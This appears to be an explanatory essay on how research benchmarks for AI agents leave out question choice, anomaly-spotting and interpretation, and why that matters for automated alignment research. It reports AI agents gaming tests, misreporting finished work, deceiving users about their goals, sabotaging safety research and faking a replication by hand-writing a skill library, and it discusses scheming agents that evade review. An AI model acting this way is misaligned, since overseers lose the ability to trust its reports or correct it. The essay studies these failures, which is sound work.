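# What Replication and Scored Engineering Tasks Leave Out of AI Research, and Where the Risks to Alignment Work Lie

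## The stages of a research project and the ways each can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write and run code, read files, search the web and act on the results over many steps. Developers and academic groups now test such agents as researchers, often through paper replication, in which they give the agent a published paper and ask it to reproduce the results. Replication is usually a graded task, meaning one scored by a metric, test or rubric fixed before the agent starts.

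How good these agents are matters especially in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A leading proposal for aligning systems more capable than people is to let agents do a growing share of that research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute find this proposal riskier than it looks. To follow their argument, readers need to know what a researcher does besides running experiments.

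*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a project can fail at any of several choices, and that the outcome alone does not show which choices were sound. So it helps to divide a project into six stages.

1. Choosing the question. Someone decides what is worth finding out with the time and money at hand. The judgment involved, which the researcher has to exercise before any results exist, goes by the name of research taste.
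2. Forming hypotheses. The researcher proposes answers definite enough to fail. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a test of agents on open research questions, required them to name a result that would prove their hypothesis wrong before going on.
3. Designing controls. A control condition is a comparison run that rules out another explanation of a result.
4. Implementing and running. This is the engineering: building the dataset, writing the code, training the model, collecting the numbers.
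5. Noticing anomalies. An anomaly is an observation that the researcher's current explanation did not predict. It may be a bug or a discovery, and someone has to decide whether to chase it.
6. Deciding what the result shows and whether it matters.

Other papers divide the process differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) also has six stages, but it starts with literature review and includes producing a paper. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from real researchers' work sessions, has seven, from literature survey to writing, with no separate stage for controls or anomalies. The list above is ordered for convenience, and research doesn't always follow that order. In the study that follows, for example, the anomaly came before the question.

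### An example: emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained a well-behaved language model on a narrow set of bad examples, and it began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026).

The team originally set out to study whether language models can describe habits they learned in training. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small specialized dataset) on choices that favored risk, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then described itself as "bold" and "risk-seeking", though words like "risk" appeared nowhere in the training data. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025)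 that the team wanted another example and he suggested a dataset of insecure code from an older paper by the AI company Anthropic. In each of the dataset's 6,000 examples, a user who seems to be a novice asks for a simple program, and the answer contains a security hole with no warning.

The version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on this data could report the behavior, rating the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. When the researchers then asked it to rate its alignment, it answered 40.

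After seeing this anomaly, Betley wondered whether the model really was misaligned, since the word usually means something worse than writing poor code. His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The team could reasonably have stopped there, because an aligned model refuses dangerous requests. But they then asked harmless, open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, whom to invite to dinner, and what the model thought about humans and AI. Some answers recommended taking a large dose of sleeping pills, inviting Nazis, and enslaving humanity. Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding".

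A surprising result like this can have a dull explanation, and most of the work went into testing the dull ones. Evans was skeptical at first. Fine-tuning a model hard on one narrow task can make it incoherent on everything else, and some random output will be nasty. But the insecure-code model scored only slightly lower than before on a general knowledge test. Its score fell more on a coding test, which Evans thought training on bad code would explain.

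To test whether training on any kind of code would cause the misalignment, the team trained a control model on almost identical user requests answered with secure code. It showed almost no misalignment. Evans put the rate at 1 or 2%, about what one might expect from a model made slightly erratic by training only on code. The security holes had to be part of the cause, since the two datasets differed in little else.

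The next control condition used the same insecure code in the answers, but now the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on secure programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk named after the paper, Evans (2025) reported that this produced basically no misalignment either, so insecure code alone was not sufficient to cause it. The authors hypothesized that the model changes when ill intent is the natural explanation of what it is learning to do, and that a stated harmless purpose supplies a different explanation.

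The remaining alternative explanation was that the training had only "jailbroken" the model, removing its refusals so that it helped with harmful requests. Researchers already knew how to do that, so the finding would not have been new. To check, the team fine-tuned a comparison model to be jailbroken. It rarely gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, whereas the insecure-code model gave them fairly often and still mostly refused harmful requests, as in the napalm example.

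The model gave misaligned responses 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o scored close to zero on thousands of samples. The 20% and 5.9% figures are both correct, but they leave rather different impressions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) reported that the model gave misaligned responses "in 20% of cases", a phrase that omits how the cases were chosen.

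### Why the authors thought it mattered, and what has happened since

Evans considered the finding important for reasons other than the percentages. Before releasing the results, the team surveyed AI researchers, including safety researchers, who did not predict this sort of outcome. Nobody had noticed the effect before November 2024, though he thought it would not have been hard to discover and suspected that models already some years old would have shown it. The misalignment had also arisen without anyone designing it, in a training setup not very far from practical ones. He told Qureshi (2026) he worried that well-meaning developers may train on data that looks good to them and still get a misaligned model.

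Others drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data, and no score can settle the disagreement. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Evans for AXRP, described hearing this view from AI safety people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist. They reasoned that if a little bad training makes a model broadly bad, models must have some general sense of good and bad, so a little good training might make them broadly good. Evans was wary of this because models often generalize in ways nobody expected.

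The interpretation has also shifted. In *Inoculation Prompting*, which shares authors with the original paper, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on examples of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became misaligned to some degree. This counts somewhat against the idea that learning malicious acts causes the misalignment. They suggest that the model may "perceive" ill intent even in these examples, and that a stated purpose works by making the training examples less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

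A bigger problem turned up in the control condition with the harmless purpose. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated that condition with a newer model, GPT-4.1. The model looked fine on the standard questions, as in 2025. But when the researchers wrapped the same questions in a teacher's note resembling the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect was hardly visible in GPT-4o, the model in the original study, at 0.3%, so the 2025 numbers stand. However, the natural interpretation of those numbers, that a harmless purpose prevents the problem, does not hold in general. The researchers had to change the questions to discover this, and some of them had also worked on the original study.

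### What a replicating agent would receive ready-made

Suppose someone asks an agent to replicate the 2025 paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a well-known set of replication tasks, would provide the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not their code or the grading rubric. The agent would still have plenty of work to do, nearly all of it in one row of this table.

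| Stage | What the original team did | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Left a study of self-description to follow up a strange answer | The question, in the abstract |
| Forming hypotheses | Thought of a broken model, an effect of code training, and jailbreaking | A list of the rivals |
| Designing controls | Built two further datasets and a jailbroken model | A description of each, with its purpose |
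| Implementing and running | Prepared data, trained models, sampled and scored answers | The methods to follow; the work is its own |
| Noticing anomalies | Took the 40 out of 100 seriously and kept going after the napalm refusal | The surprise, reported as a finding |
| Deciding what the result shows and whether it matters | Argued for an interpretation and surveyed other researchers | The interpretation, in the discussion |

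An agent might notice something new along the way. If it ran the study on GPT-4.1 and discovered the teacher's note, it would have a result worth a paper. A rubric written from the 2025 text would have no item for it and count near-zero misalignment in that condition as the right answer.

### Honest error, reward hacking and sabotage

Research can mislead its readers in three ways, and later arguments depend on distinguishing them. One is honest error, a mistake that the researcher, human or machine, did not intend. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

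Reward hacking is raising a score by means that do not achieve what the score was meant to measure. Agents already do this. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from spring 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when given impossible coding tasks.

Sabotage is deliberately making research worse or misleading while appearing to do it properly. Evans told Qureshi about a model that Anthropic had trained in a realistic setting, where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating generalized into broader misalignment, and when Anthropic had the model work on a real codebase for safety research, the model tried to sabotage the research.

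The fear of sabotage is a fear of scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. By this definition, an agent can occasionally cheat on a test without scheming, because a schemer has a longer-term purpose and hides it. Evans mentioned an Anthropic finding that comes close to scheming, in which a model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was reward and that people would not like this, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful.

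The three can look the same to a reviewer reading the results. If an agent had run the control condition with the harmless purpose and reported no misalignment, it might have asked the standard questions in good faith and never thought of others, which is roughly what happened to the human researchers. It might have had a score that rewarded a clean difference between conditions, and dropped the questions that blurred it. Or it might have known which questions would expose the problem and left them out.

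### Alignment proxies and the overall safety assessment

In many fields, an incorrect result of zero would soon be caught, because someone would build on it and fail. For example, a researcher trying to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers have no such check for the cases that matter most because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely deploy an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does.

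Researchers therefore measure alignment proxies, which are things they can observe and hope are related to what they care about. They test techniques on weaker and safer models, run honesty evaluations, build model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied), and use probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the sixth stage, they must judge how much they can infer about the real system from each proxy.

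The open-ended questions in the emergent misalignment study are also a proxy, and Evans acknowledged their limits. A fully misaligned model could still give a harmless answer when asked whom it would invite to dinner, so it would not score 100%, and the most worrying models may be the ones that hide their misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues show how much a proxy can miss. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers to the same questions in a format borrowed from programming, 25% were misaligned.

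A developer eventually has to use such results to make a decision. An overall safety assessment is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming. It can be a structured safety case, a risk report or one person's considered opinion. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to assess the next. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then start work on assessing their own successors.

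## What replication and engineering tasks supply, grade and ignore

Before trusting agents with research that feeds into an overall safety assessment, a developer will want to know how good they are at research, and much of the evidence comes from graded tasks. For each of the six stages, a task's designers can supply it by settling it before the agent starts, leave it to the agent without grading it, or grade it, so that part of the score directly measures how well the agent handled it.

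Ungraded stages can still affect a score. An agent in a modeling competition has to guess which approach will work, and a bad guess lowers its score. But nobody scores the guess itself, so a good idea with a bug in the code may get the same mark as a poor idea coded carefully.

### Reproducing a published result

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) supplies the most. It gives agents the original code and data from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest of three levels, the agent has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's test accuracy at a certain point in training. It passes only if every answer is correct. All of this belongs to the fourth stage, implementing and running, and even within that stage the agent doesn't have to write the paper's code.

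Every paper in the set is also known to reproduce. The designers started from 5,090 projects on CodeOcean, a site that hosts runnable research code, and kept only those that finish in under 45 minutes, give nearly the same numbers each time, and had already reproduced on a local machine. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes this as a "clear selection bias toward already reproducible projects". Papers in general reproduce less reliably. In a 2022 reproducibility challenge that Siegel and colleagues looked at, only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers with code and data reproduced completely.

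When CORE-Bench came out, the best agent scored 21% on the hardest level. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a model from late 2025 reached 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then checked the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer in a file that the agent could read without running anything. On their corrected version, the top agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores.

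PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write all the code itself. What its score means depends on the rubric. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The designers split this into one requirement per contribution, then kept splitting until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these smallest items between them, and an AI judge marks each one pass or fail. An item can ask whether the code for some step looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper's. Each requirement higher up gets the weighted average of the ones directly beneath it:

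score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each s is the score of one requirement beneath, and each w is the weight the designers gave it for importance.

Suppose a rubric for the emergent misalignment paper had a branch for the secure-code control condition, with weight 1 for writing the code, 1 for running it and 2 for finding almost no misalignment. An agent that got full marks for writing and running the code but found a lot of misalignment would score (1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 50%, whether the unexpected result came from a subtle mistake or was a discovery.

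The rubrics do include control conditions, in a sense. One item requires the results to show that removing a certain component from a forecasting method makes it worse in every setup tested. The agent earns credit by repeating the paper's comparison and getting the same result, so it could be very bad at thinking of such comparisons and lose no credit.

When PaperBench launched in 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Those models are several generations old.

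### Improving a number

The next group of tasks has no paper to copy. *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and gives the agent up to 24 hours for each. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), the agent starts with a competition description, a dataset and a local validation server. The agent handles everything from preparing the data to choosing the model. It then submits predictions and earns a medal if they would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

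This leaves the agent more to decide than PaperBench does. It has to form hypotheses about what will work, and a careful competitor would also run comparisons to find out why a change helped. But an agent that keeps whatever raises its score can do just as well. It also doesn't need to decide what the result shows, because the metric already defines what counts as better.

The best score on MLE-bench rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, but that is six medals in seven competitions that its authors selected, with one attempt at each.

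RE-Bench (Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with human experts on AI research and development. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has only seven tasks, all made by hand. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) classes it with MLE-bench as "hill-climbable", meaning that the agent can keep adjusting its solution and watch a fixed measure go up. Anthropic's environments for automated alignment researchers also have this form, since the agents in them propose, run and refine alignment experiments against a score.

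AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks taken from recent papers, makes a bigger claim. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, describe it as covering "the full research lifecycle", including idea generation, experiment analysis and iterative refinement. The agents do these things, and they get no starting code. But each task comes with a fixed problem, dataset and metric, along with the best published result. Graders look only at the predictions the agent submits, using this formula:

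normalized score = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_best) − φ(s_min)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − s_opt|

In this formula, s is the agent's result, s_min the worst result any agent got, s_best the best published one, and s_opt a perfect one. An agent that matches the published best gets 1. Because of the logarithm, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% counts as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%.

Foster and colleagues raised one agent's average from 0.684 to 0.729 by adding a model that predicts which of several candidate solutions is most worth running. This is a narrow kind of research taste, because every candidate is meant to improve the same metric.

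The agent in *AIRA_2* (2026) beat the best published results on 11 of the 20 tasks, but its developers counted only six of those wins as clean, meaning that the models were trained from scratch without outside data. They warn that the overall score can't be used to tell a better method from contaminated data.

### Grading the plan and the conclusion

Some designers have tried to grade more than whether an agent can run experiments. EXP-Bench has 461 tasks from 51 papers. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed, but it is not allowed to open the paper. An AI judge compares the agent's experimental design, code changes and conclusion with those Kon and colleagues extracted from the original work. A separate check runs the code. An agent can therefore lose points for choosing the wrong variables to vary or hold constant,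 or for drawing the wrong conclusion.

This is a real extension, but a limited one. The instructions also ask for hypotheses, but these are not scored separately. The answer key comes from finished papers, which Kon and colleagues say usually "present a polished narrative" and leave out intermediate steps. If a paper is missing a control condition, the key is missing it too, and an agent that thought of it would probably gain nothing.

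At launch in 2025, no agent met more than about 21% of the design criteria, and the best agent got only 0.5% of tasks completely right with code that ran. Those agents used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores on CORE-Bench and MLE-bench rose quickly, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's agents would perform.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) goes further on the last stage. It uses 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. In 20 cases, the human team's result met the criterion for success, a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. The agent has to find out which claims met that criterion. It also has to write a replication plan before starting, and graders compare the plan with the human team's on 30 points.

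The benchmark also tests whether agents can find new data, as real replicators often must, but only for the 19 studies whose data is on the web. Every agent then gets a prepared dataset, so that a failed search doesn't ruin the later steps. The claim to be tested is always one that someone else has picked. Agents built on models up to GPT-5 were reasonably good at designing and running the analyses but struggled to find the data.

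Replica, the task set Falck and colleagues built for training agents, looks narrower at first. It has 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers. In each task, the agent sees a paper with one results figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a data-center chip to redo the experiment and redraw the figure. Many of the experiments are far too big for those limits, so the agent's instructions are to run the most faithful scaled-down version.

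Scaling an experiment down well takes skill in experimental design, because the agent has to know which parts the argument depends on. One figure came from a paper on Voyager, a game-playing agent that builds up a library of skills, and tested whether those skills help with unseen tasks. In its best attempt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the library by hand and included skills that solved the target tasks, so the experiment no longer tested whether learned skills help, though the figure may have looked right. Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained on Replica, had its version of Voyager learn the skills first and then tried them on the unseen tasks.

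An AI judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and averages the scores. The dimensions are how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its budget and whether it acted with scientific integrity. The scores for the experiment and for integrity would catch the handwritten Voyager library. The score for supporting the paper's claim is more of a problem, since an agent that worked honestly and found that the claim did not hold would seem to lose points.

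People also find it hard to judge design quality. When Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts, the rank correlation between two experts was only 0.30, where 1 means identical orderings. The correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.19. The researchers had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement may be better on ordinary tasks.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, with over 2,400 problems "spanning the entire scientific discovery process". It combines 11 benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, several tests of finding and summarizing literature, and one in which the agent looks for hypotheses in given datasets and checks them. Its two end-to-end sets come closest to a whole project, and AI judges grade the output against rubrics. But Bragg and colleagues say these projects start "from an idea", so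 they don't test the choice of which idea to pursue. The end-to-end projects make up 80 of the 1,918 test problems, while 900 are data-science coding exercises.

The table below compares all nine task sets. "Partly graded" means the score covers only some of the stage, or compares the agent's choice with what earlier researchers did.

| Task set | Choosing the question | Forming hypotheses | Designing controls | Implementing and running | Noticing anomalies | Deciding what the result shows and whether it matters |
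|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Graded, with code supplied | Ungraded | Supplied |
| PaperBench | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Graded | Ungraded | Supplied |
| MLE-bench | Supplied | Ungraded | Ungraded | Graded | Ungraded | Supplied by the metric |
| RE-Bench | Supplied | Ungraded | Ungraded | Graded | Ungraded | Supplied by the metric |
| AIRS-Bench | Supplied | Ungraded | Ungraded | Graded | Ungraded | Supplied by the metric |
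| EXP-Bench | Supplied | Ungraded | Partly graded | Graded | Ungraded | Partly graded |
| ReplicatorBench | Supplied | Supplied | Partly graded | Graded | Ungraded | Partly graded |
| Replica | Supplied | Supplied | Partly graded | Graded | Ungraded | Supplied |
| AstaBench | Supplied | Partly graded | Partly graded | Graded | Ungraded | Partly graded |

Some of these entries are debatable, but two columns are the same for every task set. As far as the published descriptions show, none grades the choice of question or gives a score for noticing an anomaly. The partial grades in the last column are for reaching the right conclusion, and there is little sign that anyone grades whether the conclusion matters.

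Other benchmarks built from papers don't fill these gaps. *NatureBench* (2026) reviews many of them and finds that they test reading, reviewing, reproducing or rediscovering what is already known. One of them, *FIRE-Bench* (2026), gives the agent only a broad question and asks it to rediscover the published insight.

### Why designers leave stages out

Most of these omissions are deliberate, and for good reasons. Siegel and colleagues wanted tasks that were realistically hard to solve but much easier to build. Checking whether an ordinary paper reproduces can take a few hours, so they started from projects already known to work. They also excluded projects with erratic results, so they could be confident about which answers were right.

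Bragg and colleagues were particularly concerned with repeatability. An agent that beats another at a research task may be the better researcher, or it may just have had a better search engine. They therefore gave all agents the same search tools and hid papers published after a cutoff date, so that someone could run the same test a year later. It is hard to see how to do that for a task like "find something worth studying", whose answer changes as the field develops.

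A human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt at PaperBench. The AI judge did it for about $66 and matched human graders reasonably well. The judge can do this because each item is small and has a known answer. Nobody has shown how to split "was this worth finding out?" into 15-minute checks. Running the agents is also expensive, since a full AIRS-Bench evaluation takes 200 high-end chips for a day.

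Designers also favor fixed problems because these allow them to compare agents with people. MLE-bench can rank an agent against human entrants because they all worked on the same competition. It couldn't rank them on a shared leaderboard if agents and people each chose their own question.

Siegel and colleagues say that agents must be able to reproduce existing results before they can automate research. That seems right, but it leaves open how much else a researcher needs. Falck and colleagues say that a reward signal for scientific research as a whole is "hard, if not impossible, to define".

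### What a high score licenses

A near-perfect score on CORE-Bench is good evidence that an agent can get working research code to run, which is useful. In a small randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people who worked with an agent reproduced papers in about half the time. A high score on PaperBench would be evidence of a harder skill, turning a written description into a working experiment. An alignment team with such an agent would need little human time to rerun the emergent misalignment study on each new model.

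A replication score is not evidence of how well an agent would handle the stages of research that the designers held fixed. Suppose two agents each carry out a sensible experiment correctly 95% of the time. When left to themselves, one chooses a sensible experiment 90% of the time and the other only 20%. About 86% of the first agent's own projects will turn out well, compared with 19% of the second's. Both would score 95% on a replication benchmark, however many tasks it included, because the designers chose every experiment for them.

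The same goes for judging results. An agent that accepted every published claim would always be correct on a set of papers that all reproduce, but on ReplicatorBench it would be correct on 20 of 39 claims (51%).

If research skills tend to go together, an agent that is excellent at running experiments is probably decent at choosing them. The skills plausibly do go together in people. Falck and colleagues note that many researchers start out by replicating existing results and are better placed to do original work afterwards. Whether these skills also go together in agents is an empirical question, and testing it requires tasks in which the other skills are free to vary.

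Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in each CORE-Bench answer. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The agents apparently couldn't tell which of their results to trust, though there were few wrong answers to test this on, and a different way of asking might have worked better.

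The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Replica, where Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, and then looked at what else had improved. Training clearly helped with replication. The untrained model was the weakest they tested, while Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Faraday also beat Claude on five of eight tasks run with much more computing power, but these too were replication tasks.

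To test something closer to original research, Falck and colleagues had Claude invent 20 variations on published experiments, each testing either the same claim on different data or a different claim in the same setting. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of the 20. They say that "in a weak sense" Faraday innovates better, but caution that they never validated the judge on invented tasks.

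There are two further reasons not to read much into this result. Faraday uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool, so the comparison was between GPT-5.5 directed by Faraday and GPT-5.5 alone. Without results from the untrained model on the same 20 tasks, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from training on replication. Claude also supplied the claim and the setting each time, so Faraday still did not have to choose a question. At most, the result suggests that practice at replication helps an agent design and run an experiment that someone else has specified. Testing the other skills requires tasks that leave more for the agent to decide, such as shadow evaluations, in which an agent gets only the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its answer.

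## The view that the dangerous errors lie in the missing stages

Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes in how an agent chooses questions or judges results are among the hardest to catch. If they are right, it matters that benchmarks ignore both stages. They argue that a developer could have each generation of agents help assess the next, check everything it knows how to check, and still deploy a badly misaligned system in the belief that it is safe.

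Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that no agent is scheming, though a scheming agent could sabotage the research. They also set aside the possibility that honest agents fail to find a way of aligning the next system, in which case the developer would at least know it had failed. They ask what happens when everyone works in good faith and the evidence looks convincing, but the conclusion is wrong.

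### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

This view starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks made by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone did it well. An example is working out what a research paper implies. Most research tasks lie somewhere between the two.

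A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses very reliably, so they can train a model to do it by telling it when it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Hiring more reviewers can average out random mistakes, but not a bias that most reviewers share.

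They sort research tasks by how hard the tasks are to check, not by stage, but the three that concern them most fall largely in the stages that benchmarks supply or leave ungraded. The first is deciding which research directions deserve time and money. The second is judging what an alignment proxy, such as an honesty test, shows about the property it stands in for. The third is combining many results into an overall safety assessment. Benchmark designers avoid these tasks because they have no rubric for them, and a reviewer looking for an agent's mistakes doesn't have one either.

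In the early stages of automation, people would still do most of this work. Agents would improve scores on alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and put the assessment together. Later, agents would invent the metrics and propose the research directions, and would increasingly write the assessments too. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body judging what its grants have produced.

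### Why later work may not correct the mistake

Scientists have often judged badly and recovered. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that a field can do well despite its members' poor judgment, as long as people keep building on ideas and finding out which ones fail. This works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with much confidence.

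Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the difficulty as a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A drug developer can safely test a compound on cells in a dish, but the results may not reveal much about patients. Giving it to a patient is far more informative, but the patient could die if the drug fails.

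People who want more capable AI can move along this trade-off in fairly small steps. To train a system to make money, for example, they could reward it for the value of a virtual trading account, then a real account, then a whole company. The financial and legal risks grow, but an irresponsible firm could still learn something at the last step. Vague tasks get feedback this way too. A document on company culture is hard to judge, but it may eventually affect profits.

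Griffin doubts that alignment has any steps like these. The direct test is too dangerous to run. The safe alternatives are indirect, and some are poor targets. Griffin says that if developers reward agents for research that looks good to human evaluators, they may get research that only looks good. Griffin thinks a lot depends on whether someone can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. Without them, automated alignment research could fall fatally behind capabilities research, even if alignment is solvable in principle.

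One reader replied to Griffin that AI progress has been fast but continuous. If each system differs only a little from the last, developers can learn from the failures of one before they build the next. They have already had many failures to learn from. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists troubling behavior in earlier models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating on coding tests and o3's frequent lies, but he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

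This is a reasonable ground for optimism about the next small step. But developers could learn from those failures because the failures were visible and did limited damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. They doubt that methods that work on such models will work on systems more capable than people.

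### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot than people's

One objection is that human research has the same flaws. People also misread proxies and share biases, and the reader who replied to Griffin added that people, too, struggle to do alignment without a measurable goal. Bowkis and colleagues agree that hard-to-supervise tasks produce undetected errors whoever does them, but they claim that reviewers will miss more of the errors made by agents than of those made by humans.

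The main reason is how developers train agents. If they reward research that human reviewers approve of, the agent learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 errors, of which reviewers would spot 90. Training that removed all 90 would make the agent a much better researcher, but it would also make review useless, since reviewers couldn't spot any of the remaining ten. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on agents to be stronger.

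Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In their example, an agent gives away a test in the file's name, which is easy to fix once someone notices. A subtler clue might not be easy to fix, because language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from very slight clues. The model being tested could therefore recognize a test written by an agent from wording that looks normal to a reviewer.

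Agents also work fast, and reviewers with many papers to get through will probably read each one less carefully. Eventually the agents' arguments may depend on concepts that people don't have, and then careful reading won't help. The errors could also spread. People now devise most of the metrics that agents try to improve, but if an agent devises one with a hidden flaw, every later study that optimizes for it will have the same flaw.

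These reasons are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them than for the claim that agents make mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. They also cite Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These failures suggest, worryingly, that agents present poor work flatteringly, and more so as the work gets harder. But people caught all of them, so they don't show how many errors get past reviewers, or whether agents are worse than people in this respect. Finding out would require planting known errors in a set of papers and counting how many the reviewers find.

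### Ten tests with one assumption in common

An overall safety assessment can also be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that produces ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, they add up to a strong case. But all ten may rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, it undermines all ten papers at once, and the risk is much higher than it looked.

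Bowkis and colleagues don't put numbers on this, so here is an invented example. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten tests. An honest model has a 90% chance of passing each one, and a scheming model has a 30% chance. The new model passes all ten.

The easiest way to combine the results is with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each pass multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.3/0.9, or one third, because a schemer is a third as likely as an honest model to pass. If the tests are independent, the result is:

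odds after ten passes = 0.25 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

That is a probability of about 0.0004%, or roughly one in 240,000.

Now suppose that all ten tests assume the model can't tell when someone is testing it. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and if it is, a schemer behaves itself during tests and passes each one with probability 0.9, just like an honest model. In that case the passes carry no information and multiply the odds by 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

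odds after ten passes = 0.25 × (0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.025

The probability of scheming is now about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times the first estimate.

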